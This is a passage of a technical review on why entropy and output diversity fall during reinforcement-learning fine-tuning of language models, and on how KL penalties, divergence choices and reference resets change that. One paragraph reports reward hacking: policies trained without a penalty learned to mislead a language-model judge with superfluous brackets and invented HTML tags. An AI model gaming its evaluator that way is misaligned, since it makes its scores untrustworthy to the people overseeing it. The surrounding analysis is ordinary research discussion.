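The two papers' results agree more closely than their conclusions. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found gains of only about half a BLEU point on text similar to the model's original training data, where it had little left to learn. In the new domain, SFT on reference translations reached 29.4 BLEU and raised the mode's probability by only 25 per cent. The model could still learn a good deal from the references that it had not learned from its own samples.

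## Theory: what makes entropy fall, and what a KL penalty changes

A peaked policy learns slowly, and ordinary training can produce one by itself. Entropy falls when the answers a policy already prefers also earn the most reward, which is true of a reasonably good model when training starts.

### The covariance law

For a single choice among tokens, the policy's entropy $\mathcal H$ responds to one token's logit as follows:

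$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal H}{\partial z_a}=-\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a)+\mathcal H\big).
$$

Because $-\mathcal H$ is the policy's average log-probability, the bracket is positive for tokens that are likelier than average in this sense and negative for the others. Multiplying by the change in each logit, $\Delta z_a$, and adding up gives

$$
\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big).
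$$

A policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes each logit by η times the token's probability times its advantage A(a). Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, insert this to obtain

$$
\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\pi(a)A(a)\big).
$$

Suppose a policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so its entropy is 0.325 nats. If only the likely token leads to the right answer, the expected reward is 0.9 and the two advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. With a step size of η = 1, the likely token's logit rises by 0.09 and the other falls by 0.09. The covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and their logit changes is 0.036, and the entropy falls to 0.291 nats. If only the unlikely token leads to the right answer, all the signs reverse and the entropy rises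 to 0.362 nats.

Entropy rises only until the two tokens are equally likely, at 0.693 nats, and then falls toward zero as the right token's probability approaches 1. Discovering a better option therefore raises entropy for a while, but when only one option is right, successful training ends at low entropy from either starting point.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for real network weights. For an update at one position in the text, with learning rate α,

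$$
\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\big].
$$

Here L(a′) is the log-probability of token a′ minus the policy's average, and u(a) is the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the weights. The product of u(a) and u(a′) measures how much an update to one token's log-probability also changes the other's. If the gradients of different tokens don't overlap, the expression becomes proportional to −𝔼[A(a) L(a) π(a)], which is Cui and colleagues' covariance written out. Some overlap is unavoidable, because any probability that one token gains must come from the others, but the softmax derivation reaches the same formula without assuming zero overlap.

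Cui and colleagues tested the law by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without reusing samples. They treated each whole answer as one action and averaged its log-probability over its tokens. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, starting high and then dropping, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. Averaging over tokens departs from the formula, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the entropy change the law predicts than for its exact size.

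Clipping and rounding errors can also lower entropy, but the law holds without them. Petrenko and colleagues point out that entropy falls during training even when every update uses fresh samples, if the starting policy is already more confident in its better answers. Entropy falls faster when the model is better calibrated in this sense.

### What remains when entropy runs out

Cui and colleagues also looked at what policies gain as they lose entropy. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, and set the KL coefficient to zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Validation accuracy R followed the curve

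$$
R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b,
$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the average entropy per token and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. At zero entropy the formula gives R = b − a, and this is the ceiling for the run.

With the illustrative values a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy rises from 34 to 49 per cent as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.05 nats, but only one more percentage point as entropy falls to zero. If the relation holds, a run with entropy near zero gains almost nothing from more steps of the same training.

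When fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, the curve predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms that calculate advantages differently produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

Low entropy does not itself determine accuracy, however, since a policy can be certain of a wrong answer. The relation describes how accuracy changed with entropy in these runs, and Cui and colleagues say it may not be universal, since other models and training on outside data have shown different patterns. They attribute the ceiling to the behaviour of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

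Petrenko and colleagues' comparisons of several algorithms also suggest that current entropy alone does not determine accuracy. The level of entropy over the whole course of training was more informative about accuracy than its final value, and runs that differed only in their last few steps did about equally well. A different training recipe can apparently move a run onto another entropy-accuracy curve.

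Reaching the ceiling doesn't imply plasticity loss either. Cui and colleagues tracked what the policies sampled and how often they were right, but not how well the networks would have learned from good answers supplied from outside.

### Why the likelier of two right answers pulls ahead

Many problems have several good answers, and a policy could in principle keep them all. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward drives it toward one of them. They treat each final outcome as a single action. Under exact gradient ascent, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes according to

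$$
\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j.
$$

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other. As the gap between their probabilities grows, so does its share of the updates.

A policy might start by giving one right answer a probability of 0.45, another right answer 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.5, so that the ratio between the right answers is 9:1. Solving the equation shows that this ratio rises to about 36:1 by the time the policy is right 95 per cent of the time, and to about 80:1 at 99 per cent. By then the probability of the rarer answer has fallen from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent, although it is just as good as the other and the calculation includes no sampling noise.

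Sinha and colleagues overstate this divergence when they call it exponential and inevitable. The advantage of a right answer equals the remaining probability of a wrong one, so the pressure weakens as the policy improves. In the example, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of the odds of being right. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. When rewards differ, exact gradient ascent eventually finds the best action, as Mei and colleagues proved in 2020, so the action that is most probable early on need not remain so.

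The effect depends on the optimisation algorithm, although they say it does not. Natural policy gradient maximises the same expected reward but changes each logit by its advantage alone, so with exact gradients it would leave the two right answers at 9:1. The drift therefore comes from the probability factor in the ordinary softmax gradient, and maximising expected reward does not require it.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. FlowRL did the same, although it is designed to match the distribution of rewards instead of maximising their average. This suggests that something besides the expected-reward objective contributed to the collapse. Their own method, which divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group, covered all four regions.

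### Negative interference between problems

Problems compete too, because they share the network's weights. When the policy makes a small update on answer o to problem q, the log-probability of another answer o′ to another problem q′ changes by approximately

$$
\Delta\log\pi(o'\mid q')\approx\eta\,A(q,o)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(o\mid q)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(o'\mid q').
$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, reinforcing the first answer makes the second less likely. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call this negative interference when the second answer is correct. Easy problems regularly produce correct answers to reinforce, but hard ones often produce only zero-variance groups, so they contribute no gradient of their own to counteract the interference. Over time, the policy can get better at the problems it already solved and worse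 at the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this by having the base model write four answers to each training problem and tracking how the log-probabilities of those answers changed during training. The correct answers became less and less likely. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy across four benchmarks rose, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. For the 7B model on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, pass@1 rose from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent while pass@256 fell from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent. There were exceptions, such as the AIME 2024 competition problems, where the 7B model also improved at large k.

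A fall in the probability of old answers is weak evidence of harm by itself, because a policy that settles on one wording makes its other wordings less likely even if it still solves the problem. The drop in pass@k is stronger evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of checkpoints with more negative interference tended to show larger drops.

Their clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math, which sometimes reasons by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and during training the policy moved almost entirely to it. On Minerva, code was initially more accurate, so training moved the policy away from the method that would have worked better there.

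Nguyen and colleagues also found that each update had a larger effect on answers outside the batch as training went on. They interpret this as the network becoming less able to tell problems apart, which would bring it closer to plasticity loss. A simpler explanation may be that the base model's answers were becoming less likely, since the log-probability of a token generally becomes more sensitive to the logits as the token becomes less likely. Clipping doesn't prevent these effects, because it acts only on tokens in the training batch.

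### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes what the policy should converge to. For one problem, with rewards R(o) and a penalty on whole answers, the objective is

$$
J(\pi)=\sum_o\pi(o)R(o)-\beta\sum_o\pi(o)\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}.
$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by an exponential factor and rescaling:

$$
\pi_\beta(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\,e^{R(o)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_o\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\,e^{R(o)/\beta}.
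$$

Writing R(o) as β log e^{R(o)/β} and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

$$
J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).
$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. The optimum is therefore $\pi_\beta$ and nothing else. For any two answers,

$$
\frac{\pi_\beta(o_1)}{\pi_\beta(o_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_2)}\;e^{(R(o_1)-R(o_2))/\beta}.
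$$

If the reference policy gives two answers probabilities in the ratio 9:1 and they earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 9:1 for any β. If their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds of the higher-reward answer are multiplied by e, or 2.72, at β = 0.1 and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.01. The table gives the rarer answer's share of their combined probability.

| Rewards | Rarer answer's share at β = 0.1 | Rarer answer's share at β = 0.01 |
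|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 10% |
| Rarer answer earns 0.1 more | 23% | 99.96% |
| Commoner answer earns 0.1 more | 3.9% | 0.0005% |

When the rarer answer earns more, the two are equally likely at β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. The rarer answer is more likely at smaller β, where its higher reward outweighs the reference policy's preference for the other answer, and less likely at larger β.

A KL penalty thus preserves alternatives that the reference policy had. In the earlier example with two right answers and a wrong one, unpenalised gradient ascent raised the ratio between the right answers from 9:1 to 80:1, whereas the optimum under a weak penalty gives them probabilities close to 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of this optimum is 0.325 nats, compared with 0.856 for the starting policy. All of that reduction comes from dropping the wrong answer, so entropy can fall without the policy losing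 any good option.

The penalty also preserves any narrowness in the reference policy. If SFT has left two equally good methods at 9,999:1, they remain at 9,999:1 at the optimum, and fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight answers will include the rarer method. Lowering β does not change this ratio, because β cancels out when rewards are equal. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, a 2022 paper, found a related problem in agents penalised for departing from a policy that imitates experts. The paper reduced that policy's spread while holding its average action fixed. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients became extremely large, and learning slowed or failed.

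If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers has an expected reward of 1, whether it repeats one answer or produces a thousand different ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero, the KL-regularised optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. A very small penalty therefore selects one particular mixture of correct answers, while at β = 0 the mixture depends on the path training takes.

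Two details of GRPO make the formula approximate in practice. First, GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which, if we treat that deviation as fixed, has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by it. At a success rate of 25 per cent, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.017. Second, GRPO's estimate of the divergence may in effect penalise the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ instead of the reverse one in the objective above. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tang and Munos (2025) suggesting this.

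### Whether collapse is built into the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula for the optimum to argue that collapse often follows from the objective itself. A flexible model can match its target distribution under either the reverse or the forward divergence, so whether it covers several peaks depends on whether the target has them. Researchers often say that the reverse divergence is "mode-seeking" and settles on one peak, while the forward divergence covers all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds when the model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks.

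They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and common settings don't meet that standard. With a small β, slight differences in reward leave one answer with nearly all the probability. When rewards are equal, answers keep their original probability ratio, so one that was rare relative to another stays rare. Switching to the forward divergence doesn't change that ratio. In their 2026 ICLR summary, they describe collapse as the natural result of matching the target correctly.

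The mathematics is sound, but "mode collapse" covers two different outcomes here. Small reward differences can eliminate alternatives, which is a large change, or the balance between right answers can stay exactly as it was. An optimum that keeps two right answers at the starting model's ratio of 9:1 has not collapsed relative to that model, though it has not become more diverse.

GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest language-model experiment shows more collapse than their formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, at several values of β. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most produced 1, which the base model already favoured, so some must have produced 2. At the optimum, the two numbers would have kept their original ratio, so 2 could not have overtaken 1. The runs were evidently not at their optimum, and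 the self-reinforcing updates that Sinha and colleagues describe, together with chance in sampling, explain the results better.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to train one model to insert errors into solutions and another to detect them. They argue that such regularisation rules out total collapse, because every answer in the reference policy's support (the answers to which it gives positive probability) keeps a positive probability at the optimum. This follows from the formula for the optimum, since an exponential is never zero.

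But the guarantee is too weak to ensure exploration. In the table's last row, the rarer answer has a positive probability at β = 0.01 but would appear only about once in 200,000 samples. A softmax policy with finite logits already gives every token some probability without a penalty.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, state the limitation as a theorem about strategies, which they define as groups of answers that training updates reinforce together. For any ε, if the gap in average reward is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts at least 1 − ε of its probability on one strategy, even if the reference policy gives every strategy some probability. A strategy that starts at 10 per cent, against a single rival at 90 per cent, needs a gap of 6.8β to reach 99 per cent. At β = 0.01, that gap is only 0.068.

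The result depends on treating each strategy as a single action. Suppose two methods are equally common in the reference policy and succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time. If each method is one action with its success rate as the reward, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 uses the better method about 22,000 times as often as the other. If each complete text is an action, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct text by the same factor. It therefore keeps both methods, in a ratio of 9:8, and drops the faulty attempts at each.

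Which calculation applies depends on whether the network can learn to avoid faulty attempts at a method without abandoning the method. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* traces mode collapse to cases where the model cannot reach the reference policy's distribution over correct answers. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that answers using the same method become more or less likely together. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers to MATH problems, gradients were much more closely aligned between answers that used the same method than between answers that used different ones. But they compared only correct answers, so it remains unclear whether this also holds between right and wrong attempts at a method.

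### Whether a weak penalty leaves the policy near its initial mode

A KL penalty ties the policy to its starting point, and weakening it lets the policy move further. The claim that training stalls because a weak penalty leaves the policy near its initial mode therefore gets the effect backwards, if taken literally. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) blame the reverse-KL term for anchoring the policy to the reference distribution. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a strong penalty suppresses useful exploration along with harmful drift, and in *PrAg-PO* (2026) a β of 0.04 delayed collapse but kept the policy too close to the base model.

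Under a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy can favor the right answer even if the reference policy strongly favors a wrong one. Suppose the reference policy makes a wrong answer nine times as likely as the right one. With rewards of 0 and 1, the wrong answer remains more likely at the optimum only if β is above 0.455. At β = 0.04, it would have to start about 70 billion times as likely as the right one to remain more likely. If a run at β = 0.04 still favors its initial wrong answer, it has not reached the optimum, and vanishing gradients or missing samples are more likely reasons than the lack of a KL penalty.

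The explanation is more accurate when the policy's most likely answer at the start is correct but other correct answers exist. Without a penalty, gradient ascent tends to concentrate on the most likely correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues observed that, as training went on, their policies produced answers to which the base model gave increasingly high probability, and became less likely to produce other answers that the base model had written.

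A reverse KL penalty does little to stop the policy from collapsing onto the more common of two answers. If the reference model favors one answer 9:1, collapsing entirely onto it incurs a penalty of β × 0.105, while switching entirely to the rarer answer incurs β × 2.30, about 22 times as much. At β = 0.04, the penalty for dropping the rarer answer is equivalent to only 0.004 in reward, so a slight reward advantage for the more common answer can outweigh it. A forward KL penalty would be infinite if the policy lost either answer completely.

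*ARMOR* found signs of such losses under a standard penalty, where the forward divergence from the reference policy rose well above the reverse divergence and performance declined. The forward divergence also rises when a policy drops the reference policy's wrong answers, so the rise alone would not be a bad sign.

Even a well-chosen KL penalty cannot introduce behaviour that neither the current policy nor the reference policy samples. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the KL term updates the policy, pulling it back toward the reference. That can restore alternatives that training had suppressed, but if the reference policy almost never finds the right method either, the next group will probably be all wrong too.

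## Training runs with and without a KL penalty

In theory, a KL penalty preserves alternatives the reference policy had, but also makes moving away from that policy harder. Training runs have shown both effects, sometimes in closely related models.

### Runs in which a penalty helped

In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's researchers kept a KL penalty, with a coefficient β of 0.0001, throughout an unusually long run. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long reasoning through SFT, and trained it on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs. Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on the logic puzzles.

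The recipe also included a high sampling temperature, a raised upper clipping limit and a filter that discarded zero-variance groups, so these gains don't show what the penalty contributed. A smaller comparison better isolates the penalty's effect. Under plain GRPO without a penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A penalty with β at 0.0001 slowed the fall, but so did raising the clipping limit or adding an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy was too low.

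*ReToolSQL* tested a penalty that shrinks over time on Gemma 4 E4B Instruct, a smaller relative of the paper's main 31-billion-parameter model. One run used a β of zero throughout, and the other used 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without a penalty, so the schedule slowed the collapse but did not stop it. Accuracy stalled within about 40 steps without the penalty but kept improving past step 100 with the schedule. Final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher with the schedule, or about 32 of the 1,534 test questions, which is a modest difference for a single comparison. The larger model began with an entropy of only 0.17, which fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training.

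Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found a different benefit of the penalty in asynchronous training, where the machines that generate answers use a copy of the policy that is several updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, for up to 350 steps with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while a penalty with β at 0.005 kept training stable when implemented in either of two common ways. Here the penalty compensated for out-of-date samples, a separate problem from a lack of variety.

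### Runs in which a penalty got in the way

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in stages. After a first stage with β = 0.001, they continued from the resulting checkpoint both with the same β and with no KL penalty. The reference policy was still the original distilled model. With the penalty, the policy moved back toward that model, as their divergence fell rapidly toward zero, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems hardly improved. They set β to zero in every stage for the models they released.

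The checkpoint made better progress after the KL penalty was removed, so it had not lost its plasticity. But the experiment was better suited to detecting the penalty's harms than its benefits. Both runs also used an adaptive entropy bonus with a target of 0.2 nats, so the penalty could add little to exploration.

This result weakens NVIDIA's argument that removing the penalty mainly suits base models, because the Skywork team started from a larger model of the same distilled family and still did better without the penalty. Two other differences seem more important. The Skywork team's β was ten times as large, and they kept the original reference model while NVIDIA replaced it several times.

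A rough calculation supports the argument in DAPO that a policy learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. If each token's distribution differs from the reference by 0.1 nats on average, a 5,000-token answer has a total divergence of 500 nats. At β = 0.001, a penalty on the whole answer would subtract 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. A 200-token answer with the same divergence per token would lose only 0.02.

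Shah and colleagues also found that the penalty lowered accuracy when training used fresh samples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems with β between 0.05 and 1, and smaller values gave better results. On predicting the inputs or outputs of programs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best with no penalty.

The reliability of the reward also matters. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers in some runs, and a small language model judged them in others.

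| Source of the reward | Model size | Test accuracy without a penalty | Test accuracy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Checking program | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a penalty, the policies learned to mislead the judge, for example by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty largely prevented this in the 1.5B model. With the checking program, the penalty made no appreciable difference to the 1.5B model and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points.

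Developers of large released models have made different choices about the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out in 2025, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, list DeepSeek's procedures among those that combine a penalty with periodic changes to the reference model. They see little agreement among developers of leading open models, even on which objective to optimise.

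### The same β can produce different penalties

Two estimates of the KL divergence are common. With x again standing for a sampled token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one, they are

$$
K_1=-\log x,\qquad K_3=x-1-\log x.
$$

The K1 and K3 estimators of the KL divergence both have the correct average, and K3, which GRPO uses, varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient, which depends on where the estimate enters the calculation. Early work on human preferences subtracted β times the estimate from the reward. GRPO popularised adding it to the loss and differentiating it there, which leaves out part of the true gradient because a change in the policy also changes which tokens it samples.

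Shah and colleagues worked out the average gradient in each case and compared the four versions in training.

| Estimate and placement | What the average gradient reduces | Result with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL of the whole answer | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing: the average is zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No standard divergence | Partial or complete collapse |
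| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

K1 in the loss has the same average effect as no penalty, but adds noise. K3 in the loss trains well but penalises something other than the intended reverse divergence. K1 in the reward, the other stable version, scored higher than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on college science.

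The two stable versions also differ in strength. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens equal probability and the current policy has moved to 0.99 and 0.01. The reverse divergence pushes the likely token's logit down with a gradient of size 0.046β, while the forward divergence's gradient is 0.49β, almost eleven times as large. As the policy becomes more peaked, the reverse gradient approaches zero and the forward gradient approaches 0.5β. This fits measurements by Shah and colleagues, in which entropy stayed higher with K3 in the loss, although accuracy was better with K1 in the reward.

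Almost all of the forward divergence's push comes from rare samples. The gradient of K3 for a sampled token is (1 − x) times the gradient of its log-probability. The push on the likely token's logit is about 48.5β when the policy samples the unlikely token, for which x is 50, and about 0.005β when it samples the likely one. The penalty therefore hardly protects the unlikely token when a batch doesn't contain it, and it gives a policy almost no help in recovering an alternative it has stopped sampling.

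### Resetting the reference

NVIDIA's researchers replaced the reference policy with a copy of the current policy several times during training, usually when validation scores had stalled or dropped. Each replacement reset the divergence, and therefore the penalty, to zero. Training then continued with the same β, but the penalty was based on divergence from the new reference. The researchers also cleared the optimiser's state, which consists of Adam's running averages of past gradients.

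Their explanation that the KL term comes to dominate the loss is hard to take literally at β = 0.0001. If a token has become likelier than it was under the reference, the factor 1 − x is below 1, so the penalty weights that token less than a ten-thousandth as much as an advantage of 1 does. The two weights become equal only when a sampled token is about 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the current policy.

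A weak penalty can have a large effect if it pushes the policy in the same direction at every step while the updates from right and wrong answers mostly cancel out. Something like this probably happened in the Skywork run, where a β of only 0.001 brought the policy back to the reference. Zero-variance groups can also increase the penalty's relative influence, but the Skywork and NVIDIA teams both filtered them out.

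NVIDIA's most informative comparison was made at the end of the first training run. When the researchers continued the run with the same settings, scores on the Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. When they reset the reference model and the optimiser but kept the other settings, scores continued to improve. The network could evidently still learn, but the comparison does not show which of the two changes helped. Later resets are harder to interpret because several coincided with new data, changes to the reward or more samples per problem.

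Resetting the optimiser could itself have had an effect. On the first step after a reset, Adam's averages contain only one gradient, so each weight moves by about the full learning rate. At Adam's usual settings, a typical step later in training is only about a quarter as large if the gradients are mostly noise. The reset also removes the effect of past gradient spikes, which would otherwise keep steps small for some time.

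ProRL v2, the successor recipe from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), does not clear the optimiser. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, it resets the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or earlier if the divergence spikes or validation stalls. Both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising over 3,000 steps, so prolonged improvement does not require clearing the optimiser, though doing so may still have helped in the first recipe. ProRL v2 also differs from the first recipe in how it calculates advantages, estimates the divergence and penalises long answers, so its results don't isolate the effect of resetting the reference model either.

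To separate the effects of replacing the reference and clearing the optimiser, one would continue the same stalled checkpoint with either change alone, both or neither. A fifth run with β set to zero would show whether the reference needs replacing. The Skywork experiment comes close to this fifth run, and removing the penalty was enough in that case.

### Whether a reset is just a weaker penalty

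If each round of training reached its optimum, resetting the reference would amount to lowering β. Each round would multiply the current reference policy by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescale it, so that after i rounds

$$
\pi_i(o)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\,e^{iR(o)/\beta}.
$$

Five rounds at β = 0.1 thus lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.02.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts, using a learned reward model for training and a stronger one to judge the final summaries. Summaries by the one-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written ones 62.2 per cent of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1 per cent of the time with resets. No smaller β with a fixed reference matched the result with resets. Resets also improved two of the other three models but made Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly worse.

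They attribute the gain to continuing to train after the reward levels off, which moves the policy into regions where small changes to the weights alter the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. This explanation does not apply when a program checks answers exactly. Even with learned rewards, resets did not always beat a fixed penalty. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better for the 0.5B model but worse for the 1.5B and 3B models.

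*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* offers an explanation that also applies to exact rewards. The policy can become much less likely to produce a best answer during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model produces a best answer at least one time in six, then follow ordinary gradient ascent with exact gradients. Expected reward rises from the start, but the probability of a best answer first falls to about $e^{-c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward and c is a constant. Recovering takes exponentially many steps.

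A penalty toward the original model does not prevent this. To allow the policy to come within ε of the maximum reward, β can be no larger than roughly ε. A penalty that weak starts to resist only after the best answer has become extremely rare. With resets β can stay large, because each round needs only a small improvement. If every round reached its optimum, the missing reward after t rounds would be at most

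$$
\frac{\beta\log C}{t},
$$

where C is the average number of samples the starting model needs to find a best answer. With β = 1 and C = 6, 18 rounds guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the maximum.

The proof allows for rounds that only approximate their optimum, but the step counts assume a simplified model with fixed features and a reward that is linear in them. The theory also relies on a strong penalty and many resets, so it doesn't fit NVIDIA's recipe well, which used a very weak penalty and few resets. It fits the Kimi models better, because their training objective compares the new policy with the one that produced the latest batch, so the reference changes with every batch.

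### A very narrow reference

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* also explains why gradients become so large when the reference policy is very certain. The agents' actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot hand, and the reference is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, fitted to the demonstrations. The gradient of the KL term contains

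$$
-\nabla_a\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.
$$

For an action 0.1 away from the mean, the penalty's gradient is 10 if σ is 0.1 and 1,000 if σ is 0.01. Neural networks fitted to demonstrations tended to produce a very small σ in situations the experts had never encountered, so the penalty was strongest where the reference's average action was least reliable. Putting a floor under σ would stop the gradient from exploding but would still pull the agent toward bad actions. The remedy was to use a reference whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations.

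The effect is milder in language models if the penalty is the true reverse divergence. If the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million and the policy has raised it to 0.5, the log-ratio is 13.1. Lowering the reference probability by another factor of a thousand adds only 6.9. At β = 0.04, the penalty for a log-ratio of 13.1 is 0.52, which is substantial next to a reward of 1, but at β = 0.0001 it is 0.0013.

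K3 in the loss can produce much larger individual updates. If the reference gives a token a probability near 1 and the policy now gives it 0.001, x is close to 1,000. The penalty's weight on that sample is about 0.1 at β = 0.0001 and 40 at β = 0.04. The average gradient stays moderate because such samples are rare, but a single batch that contains one can still push the policy sharply back toward the reference.

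### Trials of other divergences

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to which divergence they use. It replaces the reverse KL penalty with divergences that penalize a policy for dropping the reference policy's answers, including the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the trained and reference policies with their average. These two improved pass@1 and pass@k, and performance outside the training domain remained strong. In one comparison, training with the reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while training with the forward KL produced several.

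The forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers, so samples from the reference can preserve an alternative even after the current policy has stopped producing it. At the optimum, it also leaves lower-reward answers with more probability than the reverse KL does. In the earlier example of a rarer answer that starts at 10 per cent and earns 0.1 less than its rival, with β = 0.01, the answer ends at 0.0005 per cent under the reverse KL and 0.9 per cent under the forward KL. At 0.9 per cent, it would appear in about one in fourteen groups of eight answers.

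The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives weaker protection in theory. The theorem about large reward gaps in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, by Huang, Xu and Li, applies to both this divergence and the reverse KL. The good results in *The Choice of Divergence* are consistent with this, because training may stop well before the optimum and the gaps may be small.

The forward KL's disadvantage is that it also preserves wrong answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise by splitting the forward KL into three parts, which penalise changes in the overall success rate, the mix of right answers and the mix of wrong answers. If the reference is right 20 per cent of the time, improving to 80 per cent adds 0.83β to the penalty through the first part alone. At β = 0.04, the best attainable success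 rate is 96.8 per cent. The reverse KL also keeps the success rate below 100 per cent, but only negligibly at that β.
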